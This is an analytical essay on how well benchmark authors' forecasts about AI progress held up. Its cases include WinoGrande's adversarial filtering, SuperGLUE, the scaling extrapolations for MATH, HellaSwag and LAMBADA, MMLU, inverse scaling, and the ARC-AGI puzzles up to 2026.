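Sakaguchi and colleagues used a more careful filter for WinoGrande (2019), whose training problems helped RoBERTa to pass 90% on the Winograd schemas. They had noticed that people who write many test questions repeat themselves without meaning to, and that a neural network can pick up the repeated patterns. Their procedure for removing such patterns had four steps:

1. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 fill-in-the-blank questions in the Winograd style. Three other workers checked each one, and 53,000 passed.
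2. The authors fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and set them aside. They used the resulting model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording.
3. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 random questions, to predict the answer from the numbers alone, and tested each classifier on the questions it had not seen.
4. They removed up to 500 questions that the classifiers had answered correctly at least 75% of the time, then repeated the last two steps until fewer than 500 qualified.

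This left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 formed the test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it and people scored 94.0%.

This procedure largely avoids the rerun problem because many classifiers vote. It would remove the 600 easy items from the invented pool and keep all 200 guesses and the 200 failures. The model would score 25% on the first run and about the same on the second. The problem of particular weaknesses remains, because the filter was based on RoBERTa, which was also the best system the authors tested.

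Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much this matters. They ran an adapted version of the procedure on four existing datasets, basing the filter on 18 different models in turn. Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all models. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The selected items are therefore harder in general, but scores dropped much more for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators disagreed, a problem similar to that of the faulty answer key.

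Filtering can also remove legitimate questions that the model happens to handle well, a criticism that *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* makes. In one pair discarded from WinoGrande, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The filter flagged the pair because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, but the answer also follows from the common-sense knowledge that animals like to play with what excites them.

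WinoGrande reports similar evidence in a footnote. RoBERTa scored no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but 74.7% when it trained on about 10,000 from the unfiltered collection, most of which the filter had discarded. Since the test questions had all passed the filter, RoBERTa must have learned something from the discarded questions that helped it answer questions without the patterns the filter could detect. The discarded material therefore can't all have been shortcuts.

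Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the best models of 2019 would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people, about three times as many as they had. Results from better models don't refute this estimate, which extrapolated from existing models, but they do show that it was a poor guide to how models would improve. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. Kocijan and colleagues cite 91.2% for UNICORN, a system from 2021. Both scores are below the human 94%, but they come from old models, so they don't show that the benchmark is still unsolved.

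### The case for filtering

Unfiltered tests can mislead even more. On the Easy and Challenge questions together, the search program scores about 50%, twice the guessing rate, without reasoning. Clark and colleagues argued that researchers using such a test would keep improving simple search programs and mistake the gains for progress on the harder questions.

WinoGrande's filter also worked as intended in one important respect. RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, when given only the words near and after the blank. Its 79.1% on whole sentences therefore depended on the earlier part, where the two candidate answers appear. For comparing current systems, a test that excludes shortcuts and leaves room for improvement is more useful than one on which every model scores 95%.

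These are good reasons to build benchmarks this way, as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam also did, but they don't justify treating the resulting low scores as a forecast.

### SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE (2019), which selected whole tasks, did make a forecast. Its predecessor, GLUE, averaged scores on nine tests of English understanding. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the top score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch in 2018 to 83.9 in May 2019. It estimated human performance at 87.1, using non-experts who had seen brief instructions and 20 examples per task. By early July a model had scored 88.4.

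Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (*SuperGLUE*, 2019) asked other researchers for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. After removing those with unsuitable formats or licences, they tested BERT and people on the rest. They dropped tasks that were too hard for people without training or too easy for BERT. BERT scored 91.9% on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 84% for people. People led by 88.4% to 82.3% on a test of judging whether search queries are well-formed questions, but this gap was "smaller than we were willing to tolerate". The final eight tasks included the two hardest from GLUE. Across all eight, BERT averaged 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related tasks, and people averaged 89.8.

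Wang and colleagues wrote that significant progress "should require substantive innovations in a number of core areas of machine learning". They listed sample-efficient learning (learning from few examples) and transfer, multitask, and unsupervised or self-supervised learning. Pretraining is a form of self-supervised learning. They were firmer in their conclusion, where they expected that further progress in such techniques "will be necessary to approach human-level performance", given how difficult SuperGLUE was for BERT.

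The premise about BERT is the weak point, because Wang and colleagues had excluded tasks on which BERT did well. Their version of the Winograd schemas shows how this can inflate the gap between models and people. BERT scored 64.3% on it, slightly worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. Wang and colleagues thought this was probably because the training set was small and BERT had no additional problems to train on. They noted that other groups had recently used such problems to reach 90.4% on GLUE's version of the task. About a quarter of the 18-point gap between people and the better BERT baseline therefore came from a task for which researchers had already published a remedy.

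The gap closed quickly:

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 |
| December 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 |
| January 2021 | T5 + Meena | 90.2 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 |

RoBERTa is essentially BERT with more pretraining, and T5, a Google model, has 11 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as BERT. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reported a score within a point of the human score. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) judged that the jump from BERT to T5 "does not reflect significant modeling innovations", because the two models differ mainly in scale.

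Microsoft's DeBERTa was the first to pass the human score, on 29 December 2020, about 20 months after SuperGLUE appeared. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, describe several changes:

- The model represents each word with one set of numbers for its content and another for its position, and uses both to decide how strongly words should influence each other.
- It takes account of a word's absolute place in the sentence just before it predicts a hidden word.
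- During fine-tuning, it learns to give the same answer when the developers slightly disturb the numbers that represent the words.
- The developers also enlarged it to 1.5 billion parameters and doubled its training text to 160 gigabytes.

The new parts did help. In a small version of the model, the first two raised accuracy on a reading test from 66.8% to 71.7%, and the full model beat T5 with about a seventh of the parameters. But He and colleagues attribute the final gain that took the score above the human one to the larger model, and they did not measure how much each change contributed to the SuperGLUE score.

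DeBERTa's average score was 0.1 points higher than people's, but people were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. The model came out ahead overall because of a nine-point lead on MultiRC, a test in which a reader must judge each possible answer to a question about a paragraph. Pengcheng He and colleagues wrote that the model was by no means at the human level of language understanding.

On the narrow reading of "scaling", the forecast about significant progress was wrong. By October 2019, RoBERTa and T5 had closed about 96% of the gap between BERT's score and the human score, mainly by using more of a known method. They had also approached human-level performance, the only threshold in the firmer sentence. T5 did stop just short of the human score, and DeBERTa, which passed it, had new components. This supports a claim about the last point, but not the claim Wang and colleagues made about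 most of the gap.

The wide reading makes their claim easier to defend but much less informative. Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's authors, told VentureBeat that passing the human score reflected innovations including self-supervised learning. If training a larger model on more raw text counts as an innovation in self-supervised learning, the forecast came true. But BERT already learned this way, and the same result is also a success for scaling. Someone in 2019 could not have used the forecast to judge whether larger models would pass SuperGLUE, because it was consistent with either answer.

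Sample-efficient learning is the best case for the authors' list. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that in 2020 GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE when given only 32 examples of each task. This matched the better BERT baseline, which was trained on thousands of examples for most of the tasks. It was a real advance in learning from few examples, and it came mainly from making a language model much larger.

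## Claims extrapolated from scaling curves

SuperGLUE's forecast rested mainly on the scores of one model, BERT. Other benchmark authors test models of several sizes, draw a line through the scores and extend it to estimate how large a model would have to be to pass. Readers can recompute that estimate, see how much it depends on each measurement, and compare the line with the scores of larger models when those appear.

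### The estimate for MATH

The best-known estimate of this kind came with MATH (2021), a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on AMPS, their 23-gigabyte collection of mathematics exercises, then fine-tuned them on 7,500 of the MATH problems. They tested the models on the other 5,000, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the official one. The smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%.

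"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" calculates that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% if the score keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-3, the largest model tested, had about $10^{11}$. The 40% target was modest, equal to the score of a computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics and solved 8 of 20 problems by hand in an hour.

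"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that, if trends continued, larger models built on the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models, would not solve MATH any time soon. It also concluded that large strides with a practical amount of resources would likely need "new algorithmic advancements". The paper's last paragraph goes further and makes "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" the condition for strong performance.

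Hendrycks and colleagues were sceptical about scale for MATH in particular, not in general. They wrote that enormous models had nearly solved most other text-based tasks. Using the same kind of extrapolation, they predicted that larger models alone would soon solve LogiQA, a test made of logic puzzles.

Two other results seemed to confirm the exception. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and eight solved problems in its prompt, scored only 5.2%, less than a GPT-2 model about a hundredth of its size. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong, and added that written solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes.

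The GPT-3 result was weaker evidence about model size than it looked. GPT-3 had not trained on AMPS or MATH, the eight examples gave answers without the steps, and the testers let it write at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would also do badly on competition problems under those conditions.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The estimate assumes that accuracy $a$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

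$$a(N) = a_0 + b\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the score of a model with $N_0$ parameters and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Between the smallest and largest GPT-2 the score rose by 1.5 points while size grew 15-fold, so $b = 1.5/\log_{10}15 \approx 1.28$. The largest model was 33.1 points short of 40%. Closing that gap takes $33.1/1.28 \approx 26$ further tenfold increases, which turns 1.5 billion parameters into about $10^{35}$.

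Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

| Scores used | Gain per tenfold increase | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest GPT-2 | 1.28 points | about $10^{35}$ |
| All four GPT-2 models, least-squares line | 1.22 points | about $10^{36}$ |
| Smallest and largest, with the largest at 7.4% | 1.70 points | about $10^{28}$ |
| Smallest and largest, with the largest at 6.4% | 0.85 points | about $10^{49}$ |
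| GPT-3 with 13 and 175 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 1.95 points | about $10^{29}$ |

Chance could easily produce a half-point difference. A score of 6.9% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.36 points, and the difference between the two GPT-2 scores has a standard error of nearly 0.5 points if their errors are independent. One standard error in either direction therefore gives a range of $10^{28}$ to $10^{49}$ for the estimate. The four models cover little more than one tenfold increase in size, while the line extends over 26 tenfold increases.

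Every number in the last column is far beyond what is practical, so this sampling error doesn't overturn the conclusion that plain scaling would not work. The assumption that the trend is a straight line is more doubtful. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it solves the problem with probability $p^{10}$. At $p = 0.75$ it solves 6% of problems, at $p = 0.90$ it solves 35%, and at $p = 0.95$ it solves 60%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore raise the score very slowly at first and then quickly. Four scores between 5% and 7% are not enough to distinguish the beginning of such a curve from a straight line.

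### From 7% to 95%

About 15 months after MATH appeared, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took three sizes of PaLM, a general Google language model, and trained them further on 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Their prompt included four problems with worked solutions, and Minerva wrote out a solution before each answer. In a second set of tests, they generated 64 solutions to each problem with the largest model and 256 with the others, then took the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions share the same final answer, while the answers from incorrect solutions can differ.

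| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

A model with 62 billion parameters had passed 40%. Models soon passed it without voting too. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) cites 42.5% for a single answer from GPT-4 and 33.2% for PaLM 2. In May 2023 another group reported 78% on a representative sample of the test problems. It used a verifier, a second model trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps, to choose among candidate solutions.

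Reasoning models closed most of the remaining gap on MATH. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 60.3% for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model of that year, and 94.8% for o1, the reasoning model from the PlanBench tests. The best human participants in the MATH paper, one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had solved 18 of 20 problems (90%). OpenAI wrote that the leading models now did so well on MATH that it was no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

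Even small models have since done well on the kind of problem that Hendrycks and colleagues put at their highest difficulty level, those from the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Olympiad. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME with access to tools. The estimate for reaching 40% on MATH was about $10^{25}$ times as many parameters.

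### What held and what failed

PaLM's scores are the fairest test of the GPT-2 line, because PaLM was a much larger model without Minerva's extra training on mathematics. The line, extended to 540 billion parameters, gives 10.2%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough, since the GPT-2 models were trained on AMPS and MATH and PaLM was not. Still, the score after a 360-fold increase in size was about as low as Hendrycks and colleagues would have expected. Their conditional forecast, read literally, held as far as anyone tested it, but most readers would have taken it to mean that MATH would stay out of reach for a long time, which was badly wrong.

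The straight line may also have underestimated the gains from scale. Per tenfold increase in parameters, PaLM gained 3.4 points between the smallest and middle of its three models and 4.7 between the middle and largest. At the second rate it would reach 40% near $10^{18}$ parameters. That is still millions of times the size of the largest PaLM, but the estimated size had shrunk by a factor of about $10^{17}$ in little more than a year.

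On the narrow reading, the scaling claim has good support up to 540 billion parameters. Beyond that it is open, because developers have since changed their data and training methods along with the size of their models. On the wide reading, the claim is false. Size also mattered much more once the training text contained enough mathematics, which the models in the GPT-2 experiment lacked. Minerva's score rose from 14.1% to 33.6% between its smallest and largest versions.

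Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that new ideas were needed for two different goals. They were wrong about the first, large strides. Minerva scored 33.6% with a single solution, almost five times the previous best, through next-token training on more mathematical text and worked examples in the prompt. The MATH paper had already used extra mathematics training and written-out solutions, and GPT-3 had popularised examples in the prompt in 2020. Minerva's methods therefore don't count as new ideas under the rule that excludes new data and new combinations of published methods.

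The MATH paper contained some evidence, though ambiguous, that suitable training data could substitute for model size. After training on AMPS, the GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that was fine-tuned without AMPS. But when the team added three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website, a GPT-2 model's score fell slightly, from 6.2% to 6.0%, even though ordinary mathematical writing from the web made up half of the data that later worked for Minerva.

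The claim that MATH needed new ideas held up better for strong performance. The largest gains after Minerva's single-solution score came from majority voting over sampled solutions, verifiers that grade each step, and reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Researchers published the first two methods in usable form only after MATH appeared. o1, which used the third, scored 34 points higher than GPT-4o.

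In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) complicate this by reporting that many open models with at most 8 billion parameters solve nearly every problem in MATH-500, a common subset of MATH, when given 1,024 attempts at each. They infer that the usual reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. If so, the ability came from pretraining rather than from the later methods.

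That inference is too strong as an argument against the 2021 claim. A model given 1,024 attempts can hit a small whole number by luck, and picking out the right attempt requires the answer key. Several of the "base" models in the study had also learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A model that is right once in a thousand tries has not solved a benchmark that scores a single answer. So the stronger sentence in the MATH paper was probably right in part, though it would have led a reader in 2021 to expect progress to take much longer than it did.

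### HellaSwag's billion GPU-hours

Two years before *MATH*, *HellaSwag* made a similar estimate in hours of computing. It replaced *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which asked models to choose which of four sentences best continues a video caption. People scored 88% on *SWAG* and the best models scored under 60%, but BERT came out soon afterwards and scored over 86%.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings without the caption, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. A model can't judge what happens next without knowing what happened before, so BERT was recognising the style of the wrong endings, which a weak language model had written.

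HellaSwag used a stronger generator, OpenAI's first GPT, and added passages from the how-to website WikiHow. Its adversarial filter was BERT-Large, the larger of the two standard BERT models. The procedure replaced any wrong ending that BERT-Large easily spotted. People scored 95.6% on the finished benchmark, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

Zellers and colleagues then plotted several models' accuracy against their pretraining time, converted to hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card at the time. By extending the line, they estimated that reaching human accuracy would take $10^9$ hours, or more than 100,000 years on one card, "unless algorithmic improvements are made". They called this a rough estimate and said they expected pretraining to keep delivering progress.

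The HellaSwag line had a flaw that the MATH line did not. Its best model, BERT-Large, was also the filter, so the benchmark contained wrong endings chosen to fool that model. HellaSwag also reports a side experiment that used the smaller BERT-Base as the filter, and there BERT-Large scored 63%. Lowering the best model's score flattens the line, so the line takes longer to reach any target.

Scores on HellaSwag rose fast. A year after the benchmark appeared, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported 79.3% for GPT-3 with examples in the prompt and 85.6% for ALUM, a fine-tuned model. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Humans achieve over 95% accuracy, while no model surpasses 50% accuracy. (2019)*, a participant says that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini report results close to or matching the human 95%, but the participant distrusts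 how they measured them.

It is harder to say whether the figure of $10^9$ hours was wrong. According to Nvidia's *Megatron-LM*, a set of slides from 2020, training the 17-billion-parameter model Turing-NLG took 400 GPUs 60 days, or 576,000 GPU-hours. The estimate was about 1,700 times as large, ignoring differences between the GPUs. An increase of that size is expensive, but faster chips and bigger budgets can supply it, whereas they could not supply $10^{35}$ parameters. OpenAI and Google have not published how much computing they used for GPT-4 and Gemini, so we can't compare the estimate with those models. It may have been roughly right, but a reader who took it to mean "out of reach" was wrong within about four years.

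### LAMBADA and the reply from GPT-3

Two of HellaSwag's authors, Yonatan Bisk and Ari Holtzman, soon took a firmer position on scale, using an older benchmark. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) asks a model for the last word of a passage, which people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Its creators kept passages on which simple language models failed, and acknowledged that such models were therefore bound to do badly. They added that they would be surprised if minor modifications brought those models to human level.

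In *Experience Grounds Language* (April 2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues pointed to three models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters that scored within a few points of each other and no higher than about 68%. They argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They thought models would need other kinds of training signal, such as perception, to learn the remaining aspects of meaning.

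In April 2020, "Experience Grounds Language" pointed to small gains on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, across three increasingly large language models. It argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A month later, the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", quoted that claim and called the path "still promising". GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest of the three models, and it scored 76.2% on LAMBADA without examples in the prompt and 86.4% with them.

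Bisk and colleagues called a curve flat when it was still climbing, partly because they looked at the gain per doubling of model size. The GPT-3 paper describes the evidence as a gain of only 1.5 points from one doubling. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size adds about 5 points, four times the slope of the MATH line. A straight extrapolation from the two larger models would have put GPT-3 near 73%.

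The jump from 76.2% to 86.4% came instead from a change in prompt format. Nothing in a plain LAMBADA passage shows that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put several solved examples before each one. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model in the family by almost 20. The format helped only models large enough to pick up the pattern, so experiments on small models would not have revealed its benefit. Some LAMBADA passages were in GPT-3's training data, though the paper's analysis found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

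Bisk and colleagues were right that returns diminish as models grow. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested Google DeepMind's Gopher family without examples. Accuracy rose from 62.1% at 1.4 billion parameters to 68.5% at 7.1 billion and 74.5% at 280 billion, so the gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 9 points to about 4. With examples, a model three times the size of GPT-3 scored 87.2%, less than a point above GPT-3, according to a comment on the forum post *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*.

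LAMBADA scores also rose without larger models. *Coherence boosting* (2021) has a model predict the last word twice, once from the full passage and once from only the few words before it, and then marks down words that the short version already favours. With this correction, the smallest GPT-2 beat a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The correction is applied only when the model answers and needs no further training, so the result would count against reading a low LAMBADA score as a limit on what a given model has learned.

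*Experience Grounds Language* may still be right that text alone cannot teach everything about meaning, but LAMBADA was a poor choice of evidence for this. Models lost points more because of their size and the question format than because they had never seen or touched anything.

### MMLU and scores that stay at chance

MMLU shows a different way that results from small models mislead. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which shares some authors with the MATH paper, collected multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional accounting. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the authors estimated expert performance at 89.8%, partly by educated guess. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

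*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and only the largest did well on MMLU in its standard form. The researchers then made up a test that needed no knowledge, in which the model had to pick the option containing a given token. Again, only the largest beat guessing. The smaller models could not reliably match an answer to its letter, so their MMLU scores were a poor measure of how much biology or accounting they had learned. A curve fitted to those scores would have extrapolated the ability to match answers to letters rather than knowledge of the subjects.

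The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% on MMLU for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, 7.6 points more than for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Plotting the two scores against parameter count would suggest that larger models do worse, because the plot would leave out that Chinchilla trained on much more text. Chinchilla also beat expert forecasters' prediction for June 2023 more than a year early.

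By September 2024 OpenAI was reporting 92.3% for o1-preview, above the expert estimate. The benchmark had lasted four years, which is a decent span and longer than SuperGLUE managed, so "enduring" was a fair if vague description. The claim that success requires "expert-level problem solving ability", among other things, looks weaker. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to the 14,042 test questions using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. It found that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts and gives less weight to reasoning.

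### When larger models do worse

Scores that fall as models grow would be the most direct evidence against scaling, since they need no assumption about how slowly scores rise. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered awards for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The contest's report, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), describes several such tasks but says none met the criteria for the grand prize or a second prize. Many came without enough evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

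Extrapolating from a falling curve is no safer than extrapolating from a rising one. According to the same report, some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, show U-shaped scaling, where scores fall as models grow and then recover as they grow further. Someone who stopped measuring near the bottom of the U would wrongly predict a steady decline. Inverse scaling on a few models is good evidence that size alone doesn't help over the range tested, but we can infer little from it about models ten times larger.

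### Which forecast held up best

The narrow scaling claim for MATH has the best record, because a far larger model trained with a broadly similar method still scored low. HellaSwag's estimate comes next. The paper stated its condition clearly, and the number may not have been far off, but the line was too flat. The argument from LAMBADA did worst, since a larger model of the same general kind disproved it within weeks.

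Much of the difference between the useful part of the MATH forecast and its famous figure of $10^{35}$ parameters comes from how far each extrapolated the trend line. The largest PaLM is about 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-2, a distance roughly twice the range the line was fitted on, and over that distance the line was off by less than two percentage points. The $10^{35}$ figure extended the same line ten times as far. It also estimated what size alone would achieve if developers never trained their models on more mathematics, a scenario they had little reason to consider.

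## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with an essay, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He predicted that existing methods would fail the benchmark, and argued this from a definition of intelligence rather than from a scaling curve. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs contests on the benchmark. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and each time it predicted that new ideas would be needed. Few other benchmark authors have made this claim as often.

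### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* objects to judging a system by its skill at a task, because developers can buy skill with practice. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself will beat any person, but someone who plays passably after a weekend has learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weights and its averages over tasks, his formula has this form:

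$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from that practice. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them in terms of the shortest programs that can do a task. He designed his puzzles to hold priors and experience fixed instead. Every test-taker sees the same few examples and needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

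Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, every input is a 3×3 grid with some cells coloured and the rest black, and every output is a 9×9 grid. The rule replaces each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and each black cell with a black 3×3 block. The test-taker then gets a new 3×3 grid and must fill in all 81 cells of the answer correctly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the third version, giving each puzzle its own rule prevents memorisation, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning.

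### From 20% to o3

Chollet wrote in 2019 that his benchmark "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He thought a solution might be program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. He also admitted that he had not established what a high score would show.

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The ARC Prize (2024), which organised the 2024 contest, gives 33% as the best score before it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts performance below 20% until 2024, but the organiser's figure is safer to rely on. Language models did much worse. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far stronger model,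 scored 5% in 2024.

The foundation took this as a sign of a wider problem. When it launched its first contest in June 2024, it argued that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) had stalled and needed new ideas. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The ARC Prize later described the contest as an experiment to answer "are new ideas needed for AGI?"

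Within a week, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported 50% on a sample of public puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and threw out those that gave wrong outputs. He then chose the most common answer among the remaining programs. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. The method scored 43% on hidden puzzles.

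GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 43% as part of a program search, so its direct score was a poor guide to what it could contribute. The method was not new in June 2024, since DeepMind's AlphaCode had generated large numbers of programs in 2022 and filtered them by running them on examples. The result counts against the foundation's claim that progress had stalled, but 43% is only about half of the 85% needed for the contest's grand prize.

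The 2024 contest raised the best score to 55.5%. Its leading entries used test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. It also trains on copies of the examples with rotated grids or swapped colours. *ARC-AGI-3* calls test-time training a breakthrough technique, although researchers had published the general method by 2020.

On 20 December 2024, the foundation announced that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that followed o1, had scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, a gain of 11.8 points, or about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in computing. The first result cost roughly $20 a puzzle by the estimate at the time, which implies about $3,400 a puzzle for the second. The foundation later raised its estimate for the second to about $30,000 a puzzle.

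### Whether o3 was a new idea

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He wrote that nobody could have got this result by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought much as a program-synthesis system searches through programs. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats the argument. It describes language models without test-time reasoning as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval" and calls such reasoning "the key innovation".

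This is a fair defence of the 2019 claim. Nobody had then published a way to use reinforcement learning to train language models to write long chains of thought, so o3's success supports the view that existing methods were not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives some direct evidence for the narrow scaling claim, reporting that the latest models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size and data. But it gives no scores for them, and Greenblatt had already shown how much such a model could do inside a program search.

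The defence is weaker for the claim of June 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* traces o1 to internal OpenAI projects called Q* and Strawberry, so the new method was probably under development when the foundation said that progress had stalled. Because OpenAI had not published the method, it still counts as new under a rule based on publication dates. The foundation was wrong that the field had stalled, although it was right that something unpublished was needed.

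o3 is a neural network, so its success on the puzzles disproved the broader claim, which many readers attributed to Chollet, that deep learning itself could not solve them. OpenAI employees described o3 as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning, with no separate search program. If that description is right, o3 "searches" only in that it works through several possibilities as it writes.

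The foundation has since broadened its definition of "program" to fit the result. The ARC Prize (2025) wrote that a chain of thought can be interpreted as a program in natural language. If so, any model that solves puzzles by writing out its reasoning is doing program synthesis, and almost any success after 2019 would have confirmed Chollet's preferred approach. His reply therefore shows he was right about the methods of 2019, but it redefines his claim about the method that would replace them. The same result is also a success for scaling, on the wide reading of that term.

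### ARC-AGI-2

The second version kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or require several steps. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At the launch in March 2025, the foundation argued that scaling up existing reasoning systems would not be enough and that new algorithms were needed. Chollet had already predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the second version, even with a lot of computing power.

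He was right by a wide margin. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), cites scores of 3.0% for the released version of o3 at medium effort and 60% for the average person. The foundation claims that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, but as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains, this means only that at least two people solved at least part of every puzzle, and perhaps nobody has ever solved them all.

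Scores rose quickly after the first few months:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | about $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |
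| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | |

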